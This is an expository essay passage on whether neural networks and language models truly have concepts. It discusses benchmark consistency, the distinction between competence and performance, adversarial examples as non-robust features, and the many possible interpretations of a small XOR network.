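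The weakest part of the argument is its claim about people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding much. If so, a correct definition is not a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and also required some correct classifications before crediting a model with the keystone. Models that met this requirement did only modestly better on later questions. But the researchers counted a concept as understood only if the model answered all ten further questions correctly, and a model that was right 90% of the time would do that in only 35% of cases.

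They also considered whether the tasks were too hard, and replied with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. It would be more convincing to give the same tasks to people who had just defined the concepts correctly, and compare their failure rates with the models'.

A more recent study, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), shows how knowledge itself can cause a failure. It tested whether models could detect that a definition had become wrong. All of them missed the fault in 69 definitions. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a faulty definition that at least one of the simpler models rejected. One definition had lost the words "in a primary element", so it no longer specified what had to fail before a backup took over. The study suggests that the reasoning models knew the subject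 well enough to fill in the missing words without noticing, as a human expert can when reading a familiar text. That explanation doesn't account for the cases in which a model mentioned the problem in its reasoning but still accepted the definition.

### Right once and right every time

The models in the Potemkin study date from early 2025 or before. Current models make far fewer simple mistakes, but still make some. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions.

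Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be correct across repeated tries and related versions of each question. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of questions answered correctly at least once and the share answered correctly every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

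The best models may have the concepts needed even for the 14% of groups that the lower figure counts as failures. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random will get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time, so occasional slips could account for most of the drop. The best models also solved every group at least once in four attempts, which suggests that they had the ability but did not always use it. This evidence is weaker for questions with few possible answers, because a model can eventually guess the right one.

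Kelly and colleagues built each group of questions from one that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures to look absurd. The exam is good at finding weaknesses, but its questions aren't a random sample of easy ones, so its scores don't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a model that miscounts steaming mugs may have the concept of a mug but have misread the picture.

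People are inconsistent too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people answered everyday questions, such as where Chicago is in relation to Ali if Ali faces the city and then turns right. When questions they had got wrong were repeated, their answers were only moderately consistent with their first ones. Almost all of them must have had the concepts *left* and *right*. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that "anthropofabulation", Buckner's word for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability, distorts comparisons between people and neural networks.

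### Failing despite having the concept

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker can know the grammar and still say "swimmed" by accident or get lost in a long sentence. Lovering and Pavlick point out that a person who mistakes a cat for a skunk still has the concept *cat*. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should give machines the same benefit of the doubt.

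Firestone's example from psychology is what babies know about gravity. Babies drop their toys as if they expected nothing to happen, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that unsupported things fall. In experiments, babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, so they apparently expected the floating objects to fall.

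Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't speak English, but that may only be because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn grammar is much better evidence of a missing ability than his failure to speak.

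Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can give machines human limitations, give people machine limitations, or adapt the task to each. In one experiment, people looked at patterns that seemed meaningless but that networks confidently labelled as objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so the researchers had people choose from a short list. People chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. The network may have been picking the closest match on its list because it could not answer "none of these".

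Some differences between people and neural networks remain even when the comparison is fair. Firestone cites a study in which nine convolutional networks learned to judge whether one shape was inside another, but did little or no better than guessing when judging whether two shapes were the same. People judge sameness easily, and neither eyesight nor a restricted choice of answers explains the difference, which Firestone considers deep. It doesn't apply to neural networks in general, since even a handmade network with a few neurons can detect sameness.

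Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, extend the argument to language models and describe three kinds of obstacle.

An unnecessary demand in a task can hide a model's ability. A model may answer wrongly when researchers ask it whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English. It often does better when they instead compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Answering the question requires the model to talk about grammar as well as be sensitive to it.

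A model may also answer wrongly because it has too little computation. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing as many times as researchers choose before it answers. It was given a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars, and had to complete it by naming what was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

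Finally, a network can have a general method but still answer new cases poorly because another process interferes. The modular-addition network had a general method before it answered new sums well, but memorised answers were still affecting its output.

It isn't always clear which demands of a task are unnecessary. Language models solved puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but did worse with a shuffled alphabet. Some researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Others replied that the shuffled version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without running code. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

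If researchers could blame every failure on an obstacle, no failure would count against a claim of competence. Kripke objected similarly to explaining meaning by what people would do under ideal conditions, because we choose those conditions to fit the answers we already consider right. In a good test, researchers therefore name the obstacle in advance and remove it without supplying the answer. If the dog network fails on faint pencil sketches, a researcher could darken the lines. If the network then recognises the dogs, but doesn't call equally dark sketches of teapots dogs, the faint lines were probably the obstacle.

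### Features that people cannot see

Adversarial examples, such as a picture of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after an invisible change, may not prove that networks lack our concepts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that the errors can come from patterns that help to classify ordinary pictures.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" calls a feature useful if it correlates with the right label. If y is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, this means that the average of y × f(x) over the pictures is above zero, where f(x) is the feature's score for picture x. The feature is robust if this average stays above zero even when someone changes each picture, within a small limit, in the most damaging way. Suppose a faint texture has an average score of 0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats, and an invisible change can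 shift the score of any picture by 1. The texture is useful for ordinary pictures but not robust, because an adversary can lower the dogs' average score to −0.5, the normal average for cats.

To test whether networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on pictures with apparently wrong labels:

1. They took a picture, such as a dog, and chose another category, such as *cat*.
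2. They changed the picture very slightly so that an existing network classified it as a cat.
3. They labelled the changed picture "cat", although people would still see a dog.
4. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

The table shows the percentage of ordinary test pictures that the new networks classified correctly. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten categories, so guessing would give 10%.

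| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | A reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures with correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Changed pictures, each with a random new category | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Changed pictures, with the same new category for all members of an old one | 43.7 | 64.4 |

If all the dogs had the label "cat", a network that learned from what people can see would call ordinary dogs cats. The networks in the last row often called them dogs, so they must have learned from something in the invisible changes.

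A network can succeed on new photographs by using patterns that people don't notice, and it may have learned something real about dogs even if it fails on an adversarial example.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, and one researcher constructed some that don't exploit useful features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges Ilyas and colleagues' account by examining whether the features they call useful are also useful to networks trained by other methods.

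People may differ less from networks than the panda example suggests. Firestone describes an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a cat to fool several networks whose input passed through a simulation of the human retina. People shown the altered picture briefly also tended to call it a dog. Much of the usual difference between people and networks may therefore come from differences in the sharpness of the images they process, though this doesn't explain every adversarial example.

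Buckner argues that these results weaken Quine's reply to Goodman. Evolution may have given us one useful set of categories, but networks seem to have found others that also support correct predictions. Some of these categories may track real properties that we can't perceive. Others may be by-products of the method, like lens flare in a photograph, which could help someone predict where the sun was but isn't part of the scene.

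### Many explanations of one small network

Looking inside a network can rule out explanations that its behaviour cannot, such as that it uses a lookup table, but it may leave several others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could check a vast number of possible explanations.

One network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are only four possible pairs of inputs, so the network's behaviour is completely known. But many procedures compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

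Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways. They first searched for circuits that still gave every correct answer without the rest of the network. They found 85, and could interpret each as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average. They then started from two procedures and used the kind of swap described earlier to search for neurons whose activations matched the intermediate steps. Both procedures passed perfectly, and together they matched the network in 159 ways.

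Larger networks had more circuit interpretations. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. No network had only one interpretation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it had fewer spare neurons, but the improvement levelled off at about four tasks. Choosing the simplest interpretation didn't narrow them down to one either.

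These numbers overstate the problem in one respect. Testing a circuit after removing the rest of the network shows what the circuit can do alone, not what it contributes in the intact network. Swapping states in the intact network is a stricter test, and it left far fewer explanations, though Méloux and colleagues tried only two procedures. They suggest a still stricter test, in which an explanation must cover all the network's internal states and researchers must justify anything it leaves out. They accept that tiny networks trained on logic may differ from large language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

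Whether the remaining differences between explanations matter depends on the question. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Similarly, any explanation that correctly predicts the dog network's errors is enough for finding out whether it will mistake foxes for dogs. Deciding whether the network has the concept *dog* requires the explanations to match on more, such as whether a single state for dogs exists, but they might still differ on how the network computes that state.
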